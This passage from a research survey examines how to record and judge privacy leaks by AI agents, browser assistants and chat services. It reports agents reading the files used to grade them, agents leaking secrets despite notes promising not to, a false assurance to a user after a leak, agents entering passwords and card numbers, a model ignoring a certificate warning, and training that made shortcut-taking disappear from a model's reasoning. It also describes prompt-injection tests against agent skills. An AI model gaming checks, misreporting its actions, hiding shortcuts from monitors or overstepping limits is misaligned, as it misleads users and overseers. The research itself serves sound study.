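All four misses came from the same attack, which added an attacker's address to the settings of Git, a program that tracks versions of code and uploads them. The change stayed inside the agent's working folder, made no network connection and would do harm only if the agent later uploaded code to that address. Developers also add upload addresses for legitimate reasons, so a rule against adding them would produce false alarms. A researcher has to know what the task required to judge whether a new address is legitimate.

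The recordings also showed unrequested behaviour in sessions without an attack. Bühler and colleagues examined 88 task-model combinations in which all three runs had passed the task's tests. In 16 of them, at least one run included activity unrelated to the task, such as contacting an irrelevant service. In six, the agent had read the files used to grade it.

### Detecting an agent without reading its messages

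An employer that only wants to know which agents are running on its computers can use the detector that Canale and Soulis built for Windows, which does not read prompts or documents. Every hour, it lists the open network connections and the program that owns each one. It compares the addresses with a catalogue of 184 entries for AI services, using the computer's temporary list of recently visited site names. If a program is connected to a model and has also started a command shell, the detector reports a probable agent. It also looks for installed products and configuration files.

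In the researchers' test, the detector found every agent in most runs and flagged none of the "behavioural twins" that the simpler rules had misidentified as agents. A scan takes about 154 milliseconds. However, the list of site names is short-lived, so if an AI service shares its addresses with unrelated websites, the detector can identify the service for only one to five minutes after the program looks up its name. The detector also ignores browser connections, so it could find the patient's booking agent only through traces such as an installed extension. A detector like this could help researchers count agents across many computers, but it could not show them what those agents send.

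### Inference from encrypted traffic

The timing, direction and size of an agent's packets reflect what it is doing, even when an observer can't read the traffic. When Claude Code searches the web, for instance, the model provider runs the search, so nearly all the traffic goes to the provider. When it opens a particular page, Claude Code itself looks up the site's address and downloads the page.

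Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *ANT*, tested how much such patterns reveal. They recorded 3,114 sessions of agents performing 20 tasks, including answering questions, writing code and attacking practice websites. They used the harnesses' logs to divide the traffic into 40,049 steps and label each one. They then trained 13 existing traffic classifiers on the data, with network addresses hidden, to see how well each could recover the labels.

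| What the classifiers had to identify | Share of correct answers |
|---|---|
| Whether a session was malicious | 90.4% to 98.1% |
| Which of five kinds of work the agent was doing | 43.1% to 72.7% |
| Which of 47 kinds of step it was performing (eight classifiers) | 35.5% to 46.2% |

The scores for malicious sessions make the classifiers look better than they are, because 189 of the 209 test sessions were harmless and a program that never raised an alarm would score 90.4%. The weakest classifier caught three of the 20 malicious sessions, and seven of the 13 caught fewer than half. Several detected nearly all the attacks on websites but none of the sessions in which an agent wrote malicious code, because writing malicious code produces much the same traffic as writing any other code.

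Even a good classifier gives only a probability, and its alarms are less reliable when the behaviour is rare. One of the better classifiers caught 17 of the 20 malicious sessions and wrongly flagged two of the 189 harmless ones. If it had the same error rates on 100,000 real sessions, of which 100 were malicious, it would catch about 85 and raise more than 1,000 false alarms. Only about one alarm in 13 would be correct.

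Identifying which agent someone uses is easier. *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis* describes AgentPrint, a system that divides a recording into 1,800 time windows and counts the packets and bytes travelling each way in each window. A neural network then compares the pattern with those of 50 popular GPTs (versions of ChatGPT customised for particular purposes). AgentPrint achieved an F1 score of 0.866, where 1 means it found every case and made no false identifications. The score fell to 0.848 when the test included GPTs outside the 50. Providers already pad and group packets to hide the lengths of words, but this doesn't hide the pause while a tool runs or the burst of data when an image arrives.

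The same researchers argue that a list of the agents someone uses could reveal their occupation. They asked 49 people which agents they would use at work and simulated the errors that AgentPrint would make in identifying them. The correct occupational group was among the top three guesses 69.1% of the time. The researchers didn't record these people's traffic, so they didn't test how well an eavesdropper could compile such a list from it.

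These classifiers learn the patterns of particular systems, so they can become less accurate when those patterns change. *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks* (Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues, 2026) reports on a classifier trained to recognise which of ten kinds of task a team of agents was working on. It was right 83% of the time when the agents in the test were organised as in training. Accuracy fell to 52% when it was trained on teams whose members communicated directly and tested on teams with a central planner, or the reverse. The model and tasks were the same, so the change in organisation was enough to cause the drop. A harness update that moved web searches from the provider to the laptop could have a similar effect, and researchers would then have to collect new labelled sessions and retrain the classifier.

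### Agents that run in the cloud

If the provider runs the whole agent on its own servers, the clinic's form never passes through the patient's laptop, and no instrument on the laptop can record what the agent does. A browser recorder captures only her conversation with the agent and any picture of the agent's screen that the provider sends. A proxy can decrypt her messages to the provider, but not the provider's traffic with the clinic. Her laptop's kernel handles none of the agent's files, programs or connections. Canale and Soulis exclude such agents from their study for this reason.

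Passive observation still works on the connection between the user and the provider. AgentPrint identified GPTs from delays and bursts of traffic visible on the user's side, even though the GPTs ran their tools on OpenAI's servers. But these patterns can't show which clinic received the form or what the form contained.

The table compares the instruments. Except in the last row, it assumes that the agent runs on the user's machine.

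| Instrument | Who received data? | What was sent? | Which prompt caused it? | What changed on the machine? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harness log | Recipients named in tool calls | Contents of tool calls | Yes, for tool calls | Direct edits and commands, but not everything a script did |
| Browser recorder | All recipients contacted by the recorded pages | Yes, for those pages | Only with the harness log | Only data stored by the browser |
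| TLS interception | All servers reached through the proxy | Yes, unless the program pins | Partly, by comparing the model's replies with later traffic | No |
| Kernel recorder with encryption hooks (AgentSight, AgentLoupe) | Servers contacted by the processes it follows | Yes, where the hooks fit the encryption library | Usually, with an unknown error rate | Files opened or written and programs started |
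| System-call rules (AgentSpy) | Servers contacted by any of the agent's processes | No | No | Files opened, changed or deleted and programs started |
| Windows detector | AI services in its catalogue | No | No | Only signs that an agent is installed or running |
| Passive observation | Server addresses, unless a relay hides them | Only a guess at the kind of task | No | No |
| Any of these, with the agent in the cloud | Only the provider | At most, the user's conversation with the provider | At most, the user's request, without the steps that followed | Only what the user's own browser or app saves |

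## How can a researcher tell that a recorded event is a leak?

Suppose a proxy on the patient's laptop records the booking agent sending her date of birth to the clinic. To call this a leak, a researcher has to show that the data left the laptop and that it should not have. Researchers can often establish the first by planting values. The second depends on a norm, and researchers who apply different norms to the same record will count different numbers of leaks. The phone studies had some easy cases, such as the 37 transmissions that TaintDroid flagged but that a map service clearly needed. Agents produce fewer easy cases, because one form can require a fact that another doesn't need.

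### Planting values that nobody else has

A seeded value exists nowhere else, so its appearance in an advertising company's traffic can hardly be a coincidence. Researchers can also tell which source the agent read from if they put a different value in each, such as one reference number in the patient portal and another in the calendar.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills*, did this on a large scale with fake passwords and keys. They drew a random sample of 17,022 skills, which are add-on packages for agents, from the 170,226 in one online marketplace. They then searched the text and code for signs that a skill handles credentials in a risky way, which left 3,156 candidates. They ran each in its own sealed-off environment with Claude Code as the agent, and recorded network traffic, system calls, file changes and printed output.

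The researchers planted fake credentials where skills normally look for real ones, such as configuration files and the settings that a program inherits from the system. The fakes resembled real keys from companies such as OpenAI and Amazon, and each contained a marker unique to the skill under test. Each skill then ran three times on an ordinary task and three times on content with a hidden attack, such as a web page containing an instruction to output the key. Because agents behave differently from run to run, the researchers kept a skill for review only if it showed signs of leaking in at least two of the ordinary runs or at least one of the attacked runs.

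This stage flagged 1,427 skills, and three reviewers compared what each skill had done with its documentation. They judged 907 of them, nearly two-thirds, to be harmless. The researchers had correctly detected a credential being sent, but it had gone to a destination that was both documented and necessary.

The researchers counted the other 520 skills, 3.1% of the sample, as affected, 437 of them careless and 83 malicious. In 237 of the 520, the credential met the threshold only under attack. Another 54 never leaked anything while running but had credentials written into their published code. In 394, a credential appeared in printed output, which the harness passes to the model, while 68 sent credentials to an address an attacker controlled. The 3.1% shouldn't be read as a rate of theft, because a key that reaches a model provider puts its user at much less risk than one that reaches a thief.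 The figure may also understate the rate of leaks, because the researchers never ran the 13,866 skills that the code search had excluded, and that search could miss a skill that copied a key into a differently named variable before sending it.

Fake credentials have a further drawback. The real service rejects them, so any code that runs only after a successful login stays untested.

### When the agent changes the words

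Searching for a marker misses a leak when an agent rewords a fact or acts on it without writing anything. In *SPILLAGE*, Roh, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026) classify such disclosures as either content, meaning text the agent types, or behaviour, such as clicks, filters and scrolling. They also classify each disclosure as explicit, if the fact itself appears, or implicit, if an observer would have to infer it.

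The paper's running example is a shopper who needs glucose test strips and whose messages also mention a divorce. The table gives an example of each kind and the number of events counted for one model, GPT-4o, running in a harness called Browser-Use.

| Kind of disclosure | Example | Events on Amazon | Events on eBay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit content | Typing "recently divorced" in a search | 182 | 58 |
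| Implicit content | Searching for products for a "single mom" | 325 | 62 |
| Explicit behaviour | Clicking a filter labelled "Recently Divorced" | 905 | 28 |
| Implicit behaviour | Scrolling through party supplies for single mothers | 45 | 58 |

A string search of the typed text would find only the events in the first row.

Roh and colleagues invented shoppers with ten attributes each and decided by hand which of those attributes the purchase required. They gave 180 shopping tasks to three OpenAI models in two harnesses, Browser-Use and AutoGen. This made 1,080 runs on the live Amazon and eBay sites. Every combination of model, harness and site disclosed facts that the task didn't need.

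The paper's main result is that agents disclose five times as much through behaviour as through content, based on explicit events on Amazon (905 against 182). With implicit events included, behaviour still accounts for more events than content on Amazon, but by less than two to one (950 against 507), and for fewer on eBay (86 against 120). Across all the models and harnesses, explicit disclosures through clicks outnumbered those through typing in 11 of 12 comparisons, by ratios ranging from 1.7 to 56. The finding that agents disclose more through behaviour is therefore well supported, at least for explicit disclosures, but the fivefold ratio does not hold generally.

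An agent that clicks on ten products related to the same private fact produces ten events, and one click that reveals two facts produces two. The 905 events must include repeated disclosures of the same attribute, because they came from 90 runs, about ten per run, and no shopper had ten irrelevant attributes to reveal.

In a small test with 13 invented shoppers, telling the agent not to use irrelevant information raised the disclosure rate from 58.9% to 86.0%. Removing the irrelevant facts before the agent saw them worked better and also raised the share of tasks completed by up to 17.9 percentage points.

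### Comparing agents that know with agents that don't

An agent that picks a clinic's "follow-up for an existing condition" option may be leaking the user's diagnosis, or it may pick that option for every user. To tell which, researchers need comparison sessions in which the agent never learned the diagnosis. *AgentTell*, in which an agent reads a secret on one website and then makes a choice on another, includes such sessions.

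In 7,630 "loaded" sessions, the agent first completed a task that exposed it to the secret. In the remaining "cold" sessions, it went straight to the second site. Shahriar and colleagues gave the agent each possible secret in turn, so that a general preference for one option would not look like a leak, and shuffled the options each time. They took the agent's choice from the second site's access log, which a real website operator would also have.

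The leakage score is the percentage of loaded sessions in which the agent picked the option matching its secret, minus the percentage of cold sessions in which it picked that option anyway. If agents pick the trade union's registration route in 90% of loaded sessions and 5% of cold ones, the score is 85 points.

Agents chose a given option in 61.1% of sessions when it matched the secret they held, but in only 1.2% when they held a different one, so very few of the matches can be coincidences. They chose the general option, which reveals nothing, in 87.2% of cold sessions and 31.2% of loaded ones.

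The scores varied widely with the kind of secret. They averaged 83 points for personal attributes, account settings and items belonging to the user, but under 3 points for the identity of the user's bank or health provider. Agents were also more likely to leak a secret they had used. The average was 70.7 points when the earlier task required the secret and 32.0 when the secret only appeared on the page. The agents' notes help explain this gap. Agents had written the secret down before reaching the second site in 93.3% of sessions where the task required it and 25.5% of sessions where it only appeared on the page. Once the secret was in their notes, agents leaked it more than 80% of the time in both kinds of session.

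The same comparison would work in any scripted run. It is much harder with field records, because a real patient has only one medical history and nobody has recorded the same booking made by an agent that hadn't read it.

### Contextual integrity

Once a researcher knows that the data left, they need a norm to decide whether it should have. Most work on agents takes its idea of a norm from contextual integrity, a theory of privacy that the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum set out in 2004. The theory defines privacy as the flow of information according to the expectations of the setting in which people share it, not as secrecy. A description of a flow must specify the sender, the recipient, the person the information is about, the type of information and the terms on which it passes, which Nissenbaum calls the transmission principle.

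A leak is a flow of information that breaks a norm of its context. For example, the norm may allow a patient to share her diagnosis with a clinic so that a doctor can use it to treat her. Sending the diagnosis to an advertising company instead would break that norm, and so would the clinic selling it. A list of "private" data types can't identify leaks by itself, because the diagnosis is on the list in all three cases.

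The theory doesn't supply the norms. Studies of agents have taken them from the user's instruction, from what the task needs, or from a written contract.

A researcher can judge a recorded event against the instructions of the person whose data is at stake. In *AgentTell*, the user tells the agent not to reveal other accounts or personal details to any website. Taken literally, that instruction would prevent the agent from booking a clinic appointment, since the clinic must know who is coming. Shahriar and colleagues avoid this conflict by always giving the agent a way to complete the task without revealing anything. Researchers also can't use this test when the user gives no privacy instruction, as when a patient simply asks for an appointment.

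A researcher can judge whether an event is a leak by what the task needs, as Roh and colleagues do, but someone has to decide what counts as needed. Chen and colleagues define a leak as exposing a credential to a recipient that is neither declared by the skill nor required for its function. Their reviewers, however, called a transfer harmless only if it was both declared and necessary. A skill that declares an unnecessary transfer therefore leaks under the reviewers' rule but not under the definition. The reviewers agreed well overall, with an average Cohen's kappa of 0.88 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce). Most of the cases they had to settle by discussion were skills that regularly sent credentials in ordinary use and resisted attack, where the verdict depends most on what the skill is for.

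A researcher can identify leaks by checking an agent's actions against a contract that sets out in advance how it may use data. The contract in *Do Phone-Use Agents Respect Your Privacy?* (Tang, Ji and colleagues, 2026) divides a user's data into two levels. The agent may use "low" items, such as a name, whenever a task calls for them, but must request permission for "high" items, such as an identity number. The researchers built ten imitation phone apps that log every edit to a form, including text that the agent types and later erases. Because each form field has a fixed rule, a program can audit the agent without interpreting anything.

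Five models attempted 300 tasks in these apps. Claude Opus 4.6 completed the most single-session tasks, 82.8%, but it both completed the task and met the researchers' privacy threshold in only 47.2%. Qwen 3.5 Plus completed 76.0% and did both in 47.6%. Tang and colleagues count both together because an agent that fails early never reaches the parts of a form that invite disclosure, so it looks more careful than it is. The simulated user granted every permission request, so the results show how much the agents asked for and disclosed unprompted, but not how they respond to a refusal.

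### Where the norms disagree

In one of these phone forms, an optional box for the date of birth sits between two required boxes. The contract's access rule lets the agent use the date of birth without asking, but the booking goes through without it and the user has said nothing about it. Tang and colleagues count filling in the box as a failure because it discloses more than the task needs. Avoiding such failures was the hardest of their privacy tests for all five models. Yet a patient might want the box filled in so that the clinic can find her existing record.

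In a more awkward case from the shopping study, an invented user says she really wants test strips that connect to her iPhone by Bluetooth, then ends by asking for strips that work with standard meters and come in bulk. Roh and colleagues labelled the Bluetooth wish irrelevant to the task, so an agent that clicks on a Bluetooth product counts as making an explicit behavioural disclosure, although many people would say it was following her wishes. They do not report how many of the 905 events on Amazon are of this sort.

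Better recording doesn't resolve these cases. Researchers can store the description of each flow separately from the judgment of whether it was a leak, apply more than one norm, and publish the count under each. If an agent made 400 unnecessary disclosures and 30 that broke an instruction, readers learn more from both numbers than from either alone.

### Using a language model as the judge

Reading thousands of sessions by hand takes too long, so researchers often have a language model label them. The shopping study used GPT-4o-mini. For each step, the model received the user's request, the lists of relevant and irrelevant facts, the agent's action, and the agent's own notes and next goal. It returned the kind of disclosure, the fact disclosed, and the evidence. Roh and colleagues do not report checking these labels against human labels.

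To decide whether an agent disclosed a fact, a judge should see only what the recipient could see. A judge that reads "user is divorced" in the agent's memory may report a disclosure, even though the website can't see that memory and the agent only typed "glucose test strips". The judge needs the user's request and the other context only to decide whether a disclosure was appropriate.

A judge's sensitivity (se) is the share of real leaks that it flags, and its specificity (sp) is the share of harmless sessions that it leaves alone. Researchers measure both by comparing the judge's labels with human labels on a sample of sessions. The people labelling should not see the judge's verdict first, because seeing it tends to shift their labels towards it. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), a study of AI product recommendations, the labelling form displayed the judge's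 verdict.

If p is the true share of sessions with a leak and q is the share that the judge flags, the flags come from real leaks and from false alarms:

q = se × p + (1 − sp) × (1 − p)

Solving for p gives

p = (q + sp − 1) / (se + sp − 1)

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives this formula for model judges and credits it to Rogan and Gladen, who published it in 1978.

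Suppose a judge flags 6% of 10,000 sessions, with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.97. Then the share of sessions that contain a leak is p = (0.06 + 0.97 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.97 − 1) = 0.03 / 0.77, or about 3.9%. About 390 sessions contain a leak, and the judge flags 312 of them. It also flags 288 of the 9,610 harmless sessions, for a total of 600. The raw figure of 6% is about one and a half times the true rate. The formula corrects the rate, but it doesn't identify which of the flagged sessions contain a leak, and only about half of them do.

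If the specificity is 0.94, the numerator is 0.06 + 0.94 − 1 = 0, so the estimate is also 0. A judge that wrongly flags 6% of harmless sessions would flag 6% of sessions even if no agent leaked anything.

When leaks are rare, the corrected leak rate depends heavily on the judge's specificity, which researchers know only approximately. If they check the judge on 100 harmless sessions, the difference between a specificity of 0.97 and 0.94 is three sessions. A judge with a true specificity of 0.94 would get 97 or more right about one time in seven. With very few labels, the formula can produce impossible values. The recommendation study had three human labels of the relevant kind for one dataset, and three of the four corrected rates for that dataset were below zero.

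A confidence interval should therefore include the uncertainty about the judge as well as the uncertainty from sampling sessions. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which used the correction in a study of reviews of scientific papers, shows a workable way to do this. Its classifier had been right on 61 of 70 positive examples and 91 of 94 negative ones. The researchers randomly redrew both the papers and the classifier's two error rates 10,000 times, recalculated the estimate each time, and reported the range containing the middle 95% of the estimates.

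The formula can't give a useful estimate when the judge misses nearly everything. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a judge of deployed transaction agents that recognised only about a fifth of the problem patterns and flagged nothing in one batch of conversations. When a judge flags nothing, q is zero, and the corrected estimate is zero or negative whatever the true rate is. The formula also fails for a judge that flags at random, because its sensitivity and specificity add up to 1, which makes the denominator zero. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) shows that estimates become unstable as the sum approaches 1.

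The correction also assumes that the judge has the same error rates in the sessions being counted as in the sessions used to check it. That assumption is doubtful if researchers check the judge on scripted bookings with an invented diagnosis and then apply it to real users, whose disclosures may be subtler and whose errands are more varied. Some of the human labels therefore have to come from the field records.

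### The agent's own account

An agent's written reasoning and its own account of what it disclosed are not reliable enough to serve as ground truth, though using them would take far less work. In *AgentTell*, 34.5% of the leaking sessions ended with a false assurance to the user. In one, Claude opened the help guide for the user's Premium subscription, then said it had used the plan's name only internally, to pick the right guide, but the website's log contained the request for the Premium guide. Claude may not have meant to deceive, since it had not typed the name anywhere, but a researcher who relied on its message would have recorded no leak.

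An agent's stated intentions are not much better as evidence of whether it leaked. In 1,383 sessions, the agent wrote in its notes before reaching the second site that it would not share what it had learned, but it leaked the secret in 56.7% of those sessions.

Training can also make a model's reasoning less informative about its behaviour. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes an example from Google's October 2026 safety report for Gemini 4 Argon. To estimate the effect of training directly on a model's written reasoning, Google analysed an existing training run for shortcuts, which are ways of getting a high score without properly doing the task. During training, terms related to shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in its solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose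 from 11.2% to 36.4%.

This was a small run that did not contribute to any released model, so the percentages don't describe products in use. But a researcher who measured shortcuts by searching the model's reasoning would have reported a steep fall while shortcuts were becoming more common.

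## What have tests of deployed agents and assistants found them sending?

Several research groups have operated deployed products in scripted runs and recorded what the products sent. They found browser assistants sending medical records to the assistants' makers, browser agents typing a fictional user's password into a shop's form, and chat websites passing the subject of a conversation to advertising companies. In most cases, ordinary program code around the model sent the data without the model deciding to, and a company can correct such code with an update.

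### Browser assistants

A browser assistant is an extension that adds a chat panel to the browser, where the user can ask about a page or get a summary of it. Most of them answer questions more than they carry out tasks, but like a browser agent's harness, they collect a page's contents and send them to a model. *Big Help or Big Brother?* (Vekaria, Canino and colleagues, 2025) tested nine assistants for Chrome. An earlier draft of the paper covered ten and reported somewhat different results.

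The researchers intercepted TLS traffic on a laptop, using a fresh browser profile for each test. They tested each assistant on 20 websites, ten public and ten that required a login, such as a university health portal. They logged in to the private sites with their own accounts, so the scripted tasks involved real records. On each site, they opened a page, asked the assistant to summarise it, and then asked about something on it.

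Vekaria and colleagues report that many of the assistants sent the full contents of the web page to their makers' servers. Some sent the browser's complete internal copy of the page, which can include text that isn't visible on the screen. The assistant Merlin also collected what the user had typed into forms. It sent its maker medical records, student records and a social security number entered on the American tax authority's website.

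Judged by what the task needs, some of this transfer was legitimate, because a summary requires the text of the page. Sending a social security number from a form is harder to justify. Some assistants also sent data to analytics companies, which have no part in writing a summary. Merlin sent users' questions word for word to Google Analytics, which measures how people use websites. Sider and TinaMind sent chat identifiers to Google, and MaxAI and Harpa sent data to Mixpanel, another analytics company. Some assistants also produced an answer whenever the user searched on Google, without being asked.

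The researchers also tested whether assistants build a profile of the user. They invented a rich millennial man from southern California who was interested in horse riding. In separate versions of the test, they revealed these five facts by typing them as searches, by visiting two web pages that implied each fact, or by visiting those pages and having the assistant summarise them. They then asked the assistant a yes-or-no question about each fact and asked it to suggest three holiday activities, counting the answer as personalised if any of the three involved horses. They repeated the questions in a new tab to see whether the facts carried over, and ran a control in which they revealed none of the facts.

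The researchers ran each experiment three times and took the majority answer. Monica and Sider profiled the user on all five facts and personalised their answers, even in a new tab. Harpa personalised its answers only in the original tab. Perplexity and TinaMind showed no strong signs of profiling or personalisation.

This method detects a profile only if the assistant uses it in an answer. A company could keep a detailed record of someone's browsing and still pass the test if its assistant never consulted the record. The method could also produce false positives, because facts from an earlier test may have affected a later one. Some assistants required a Google account, so the researchers reused one and deleted its history between tests, but they couldn't confirm that the assistants' makers had deleted their copies.

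### Browser agents

Ukani and colleagues ran 15 measurements in five groups on eight browser agents and found 30 vulnerabilities. They counted a vulnerability each time a product failed a measurement, so the total counts some flaws more than once and includes flaws that differ in seriousness. Every product had at least two vulnerabilities, and Director had seven.

| What the researchers tested | Failures | What went wrong |
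|---|---|---|
| The browser and model behind each product | 8 | Seven products worked only with remote models, and one used an outdated browser |
| Protection against unsafe websites | 8 | Six products gave no warning about a listed phishing page, and two gave none about a revoked security certificate |
| Protection against tracking across websites | 3 | Two separated trackers' stored data less strictly than Chrome does, and one kept browsing data that users couldn't delete |
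| Cookie banners and permission requests | 5 | Four products accepted all cookies in at least one test, and one automatically let websites send notifications |
| Personal information | 6 | Four products gave a website the user's details, two of them both when the details were optional and when the site required them |

Twenty of the 30 come from the product's design or the browser's configuration. They include everything in the first three groups and the notification permission that Browser Use's source code automatically grants to every site. The other ten, on cookies and personal information, involve choices the model made during a task.

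Whether an agent accepted cookies could depend on both its browser setup and the page's design. Browser Use accepted cookies on every test page when it ran in Chromium, the open-source browser on which Chrome is based, because it came with an extension that removes cookie banners by accepting the cookies. When it ran in Chrome, without that extension, it accepted cookies only on the page that hid its contents until the visitor chose. The buttons for accepting and rejecting were equally easy to use. Claude Computer Use, an Anthropic product that controls a whole desktop, rejected cookies when the banner left the page readable but accepted them when it had to choose before it could continue.

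A correctly configured browser doesn't help if the model ignores its warnings. Browser Use's browser displayed a warning on a page whose security certificate no recognised authority had signed, but the Claude Sonnet model operating it clicked through to finish the task.

In the personal information tests, the agent looked for the cheapest shoes. One page showed the price but offered a discount for personal details, and another hid the price until the visitor supplied them. The researchers also varied where the agent could find details about the invented user, Sarah. Depending on what the product supported, they put her details in its personalisation settings, a connected email account, an earlier chat message or the browser's saved form entries.

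Almost all the disclosures happened when the details were in an earlier chat. Claude Computer Use and Director gave the shop Sarah's postcode and password, among other details, and in further tests her sexual orientation and race. Director also entered her credit card number. Claude Computer Use wrote that it would do the same, but a safety alert stopped it. Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser extension, supplied only her age and postcode, and only to pages that required them. In one case ChatGPT Agent worked out a postcode from an internet address and submitted it. Agents that disclosed nothing mostly entered made-up values, such as test@example.com, or reported that they couldn't find the price.

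Ukani and colleagues report which outcomes occurred but not how often, so an entry for a leak means the product leaked at least once. They also looked only for details that the agent submitted in a form, so they would not have counted disclosures through the choice of a product or menu option, which SPILLAGE and AgentTell measured.

### Chat services

In two 2026 studies, researchers typed short questions into chat websites and apps. No agent carried out a task, so the results are evidence about the product around the model, not about autonomous action. They still matter for agents because some companies offer chat and agents in the same product, such as ChatGPT, which includes ChatGPT Agent.

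Chat services pose an unusual privacy problem because, as *Tracking Conversations* (2026) points out, the address, title and text of a chat page can all contain parts of the conversation. A tracker that records page titles might collect "Men's running shoes" from a shop's website, but "Treatment for moderate psoriasis" from a chat service, where software writes a title for each conversation.

Oliveira, Sanchez and colleagues, in *Prompt like a Butterfly, Sting like a Tracker*, tested the websites of nine well-known services, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, and the Android apps of the eight that had one. The trade journalist Luis Rijo reports in *6 of 9 AI chatbots pass chat titles or links to trackers* (2026) that the researchers worked in Spain in May 2026 and asked questions as a person with a medical condition might. They varied their response to the cookie banner, the type of account,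 and whether they shared the conversation.

The services contacted 44 third-party organisations, 34 of which Oliveira and colleagues classed as advertising or tracking services. Six of the nine websites and three of the eight apps sent such companies data derived from the conversation, for example its title, its web address, a prompt or a screenshot. They often also sent identifiers that could link the data to a particular user. Rejecting optional cookies left 80.8% of the third-party services active.

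*Your conversations with AI may not be as private as you think*, a statement from IMDEA Networks, where most of the researchers work, reports that Grok and Perplexity sent trackers links to conversations with weak access controls. In some cases, anyone with such a link could read the conversation, so a link can disclose more than a title. The researchers showed that tracking companies had received the means to open these chats, but did not show that anyone at those companies had opened them.

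Bekos, Tsouvalas and colleagues (2026), in *Penny for Your Prompts*, covered more services but only on the web. They tested 25 general-purpose chat platforms and 17 for education, health or legal questions from the eastern United States in May 2026. In each session on a general-purpose platform, they created an account, accepted any cookies, asked about the weather, started a new chat to ask for a dentist, and switched between the two chats. They then searched the outgoing traffic for the exact prompts and titles.

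The study reports that 21 platforms sent conversation titles to trackers and nine sent verbatim prompts. Both figures count iAsk twice, because its education service and companion mode appear separately in the results, but the total of 42 counts it once. Counting each product once gives 20 and eight. The companion mode was the only one of the seven health services to send titles or prompts to trackers, so the study offers little support for a general claim about health chatbots.

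In 15 of the 21 cases, a single company received both the conversation data and the user's email address, sometimes in hashed form. Writesonic, You.com and AI Lawyer sent both in the same request. On other platforms, the company would have to link the two through a shared identifier, such as a cookie, or through weaker clues, such as the user's IP address.

### How Bekos and colleagues traced each flow to a user's action

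A recording of a whole session can show that a title reached Google, but not whether the user triggered the transmission by sending the prompt or by opening an old chat. Bekos and colleagues therefore ran a separate session for each of five actions:

- submitting a prompt and waiting for the reply;
- submitting a prompt and then opening an earlier conversation;
- deleting a conversation;
- submitting a prompt and scrolling through the reply;
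- submitting a prompt and clicking an unrelated button.

The first session was the baseline. If a company received a title in the session where an earlier conversation was opened, but not in the baseline, opening that conversation was the likely trigger.

To find out how the trackers obtained the text, the researchers used VisibleV8, a version of the Chromium browser that logs each call a script makes to the browser's functions. For each request that contained a prompt or title, they identified the script that sent it and checked what that script had read from the page beforehand. If the script had read the page's title before sending it, they concluded that the text came from there. Ordinary traffic recording can't show where on the page the script got the text, because the request looks the same either way. Unlike TaintDroid, this method doesn't track data through the program, but a coincidence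 is unlikely because the text in the request matches what the script read.

They did this for nine general-purpose platforms. On six, conversation data reached a tracker as soon as the user submitted a prompt. On all nine, data reached a tracker when the user opened an earlier conversation, because the tracking code counted this as a visit to a new page and reported the page's title. A test that stopped after one prompt would have missed the transmissions from QuillBot, Manus and ChatOn. Deleting a conversation sent its title to Google Analytics on one platform, Writesonic. Scrolling and clicking only repeated earlier transmissions.

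On eight of the nine platforms, at least one tracker read the page's title. Microsoft Clarity, which records visits so that a website's owner can replay them, read the visible text and the contents of input boxes. On Writesonic and ZenoChat, it captured the prompt before the platform had written a title. You.com put each prompt in the page's address and sent Google an average of 92 requests containing it. The privacy problem arose because the platforms had put private text in places that tracking code normally reads on any website.

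### Why the studies give different figures

| Study | Products | Who used them, and with what data | Where the researchers observed | Number of runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vekaria and colleagues | Nine browser assistants | The researchers, with their own accounts on private websites and an invented user for the profiling tests | A proxy on the laptop | One test on each of 20 websites; three runs of each profiling test |
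| Ukani and colleagues | Eight browser agents | The researchers, with an invented user | Test websites, some of them the researchers' own | 15 measurements per product; no rates reported |
| Oliveira and colleagues | Nine chat services | The researchers, with invented health questions | Chrome's developer tools and a specially equipped Android phone | One for each combination of settings |
| Bekos and colleagues | 42 chat platforms | The researchers, with test accounts and invented questions | The browser's traffic and its log of script activity | One session per type of account; five more on each of nine platforms |

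All four studies included Perplexity, and their results show how much findings depend on what researchers look for. Perplexity's browser assistant showed no strong signs of profiling, and its Comet browser typed none of Sarah's details into the shoe shop. Bekos and colleagues found no titles or prompts going from its chat website to trackers, but IMDEA Networks found the same website sending trackers links to conversations. The two website findings are compatible because a search for titles and prompts doesn't count links.

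The two chat studies' results probably also differ largely because they counted differently. Bekos and colleagues tested all nine of the services that Oliveira and colleagues did, and found conversation data leaving three of them (ChatGPT, Grok and DeepSeek). Oliveira and colleagues found it leaving six, but they also counted links and screenshots. They treated Google's advertising and analytics services as third parties even for Google's own Gemini, whereas Bekos and colleagues excluded each platform's own domains. The studies also took place in different countries, where companies may load different trackers.

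Other disagreements are harder to explain. *Tracking Conversations*, which tested 20 chatbots with the prompt "pregnancy test near me", found that Genspark, SeaArt and ChatOn sent the full text of conversations to Microsoft Clarity. Bekos and colleagues, whose paper appeared six months later, found that Genspark and ChatOn sent only titles, and that SeaArt sent neither titles nor prompts. The companies may have changed their settings between the tests, or a search for exact strings may have missed text that Clarity had encoded.

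Such differences are difficult to resolve with few repetitions. Oliveira and colleagues analysed each configuration once because their pilot runs had given the same result every time, which is reasonable when fixed code sends the data. But what fixed code sends can still depend on timing. Bekos and colleagues found that some trackers reported the page before the platform had written the conversation's title, so a test with a slow reply could miss a leak. They also recorded 12 to 24 times as many leaks from four platforms when the account used a Gmail address, but with one session of each kind they couldn't tell whether the address was the cause. The conference reviewers who accepted their paper were concerned about the small number of sessions.

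### Companies' replies and later versions

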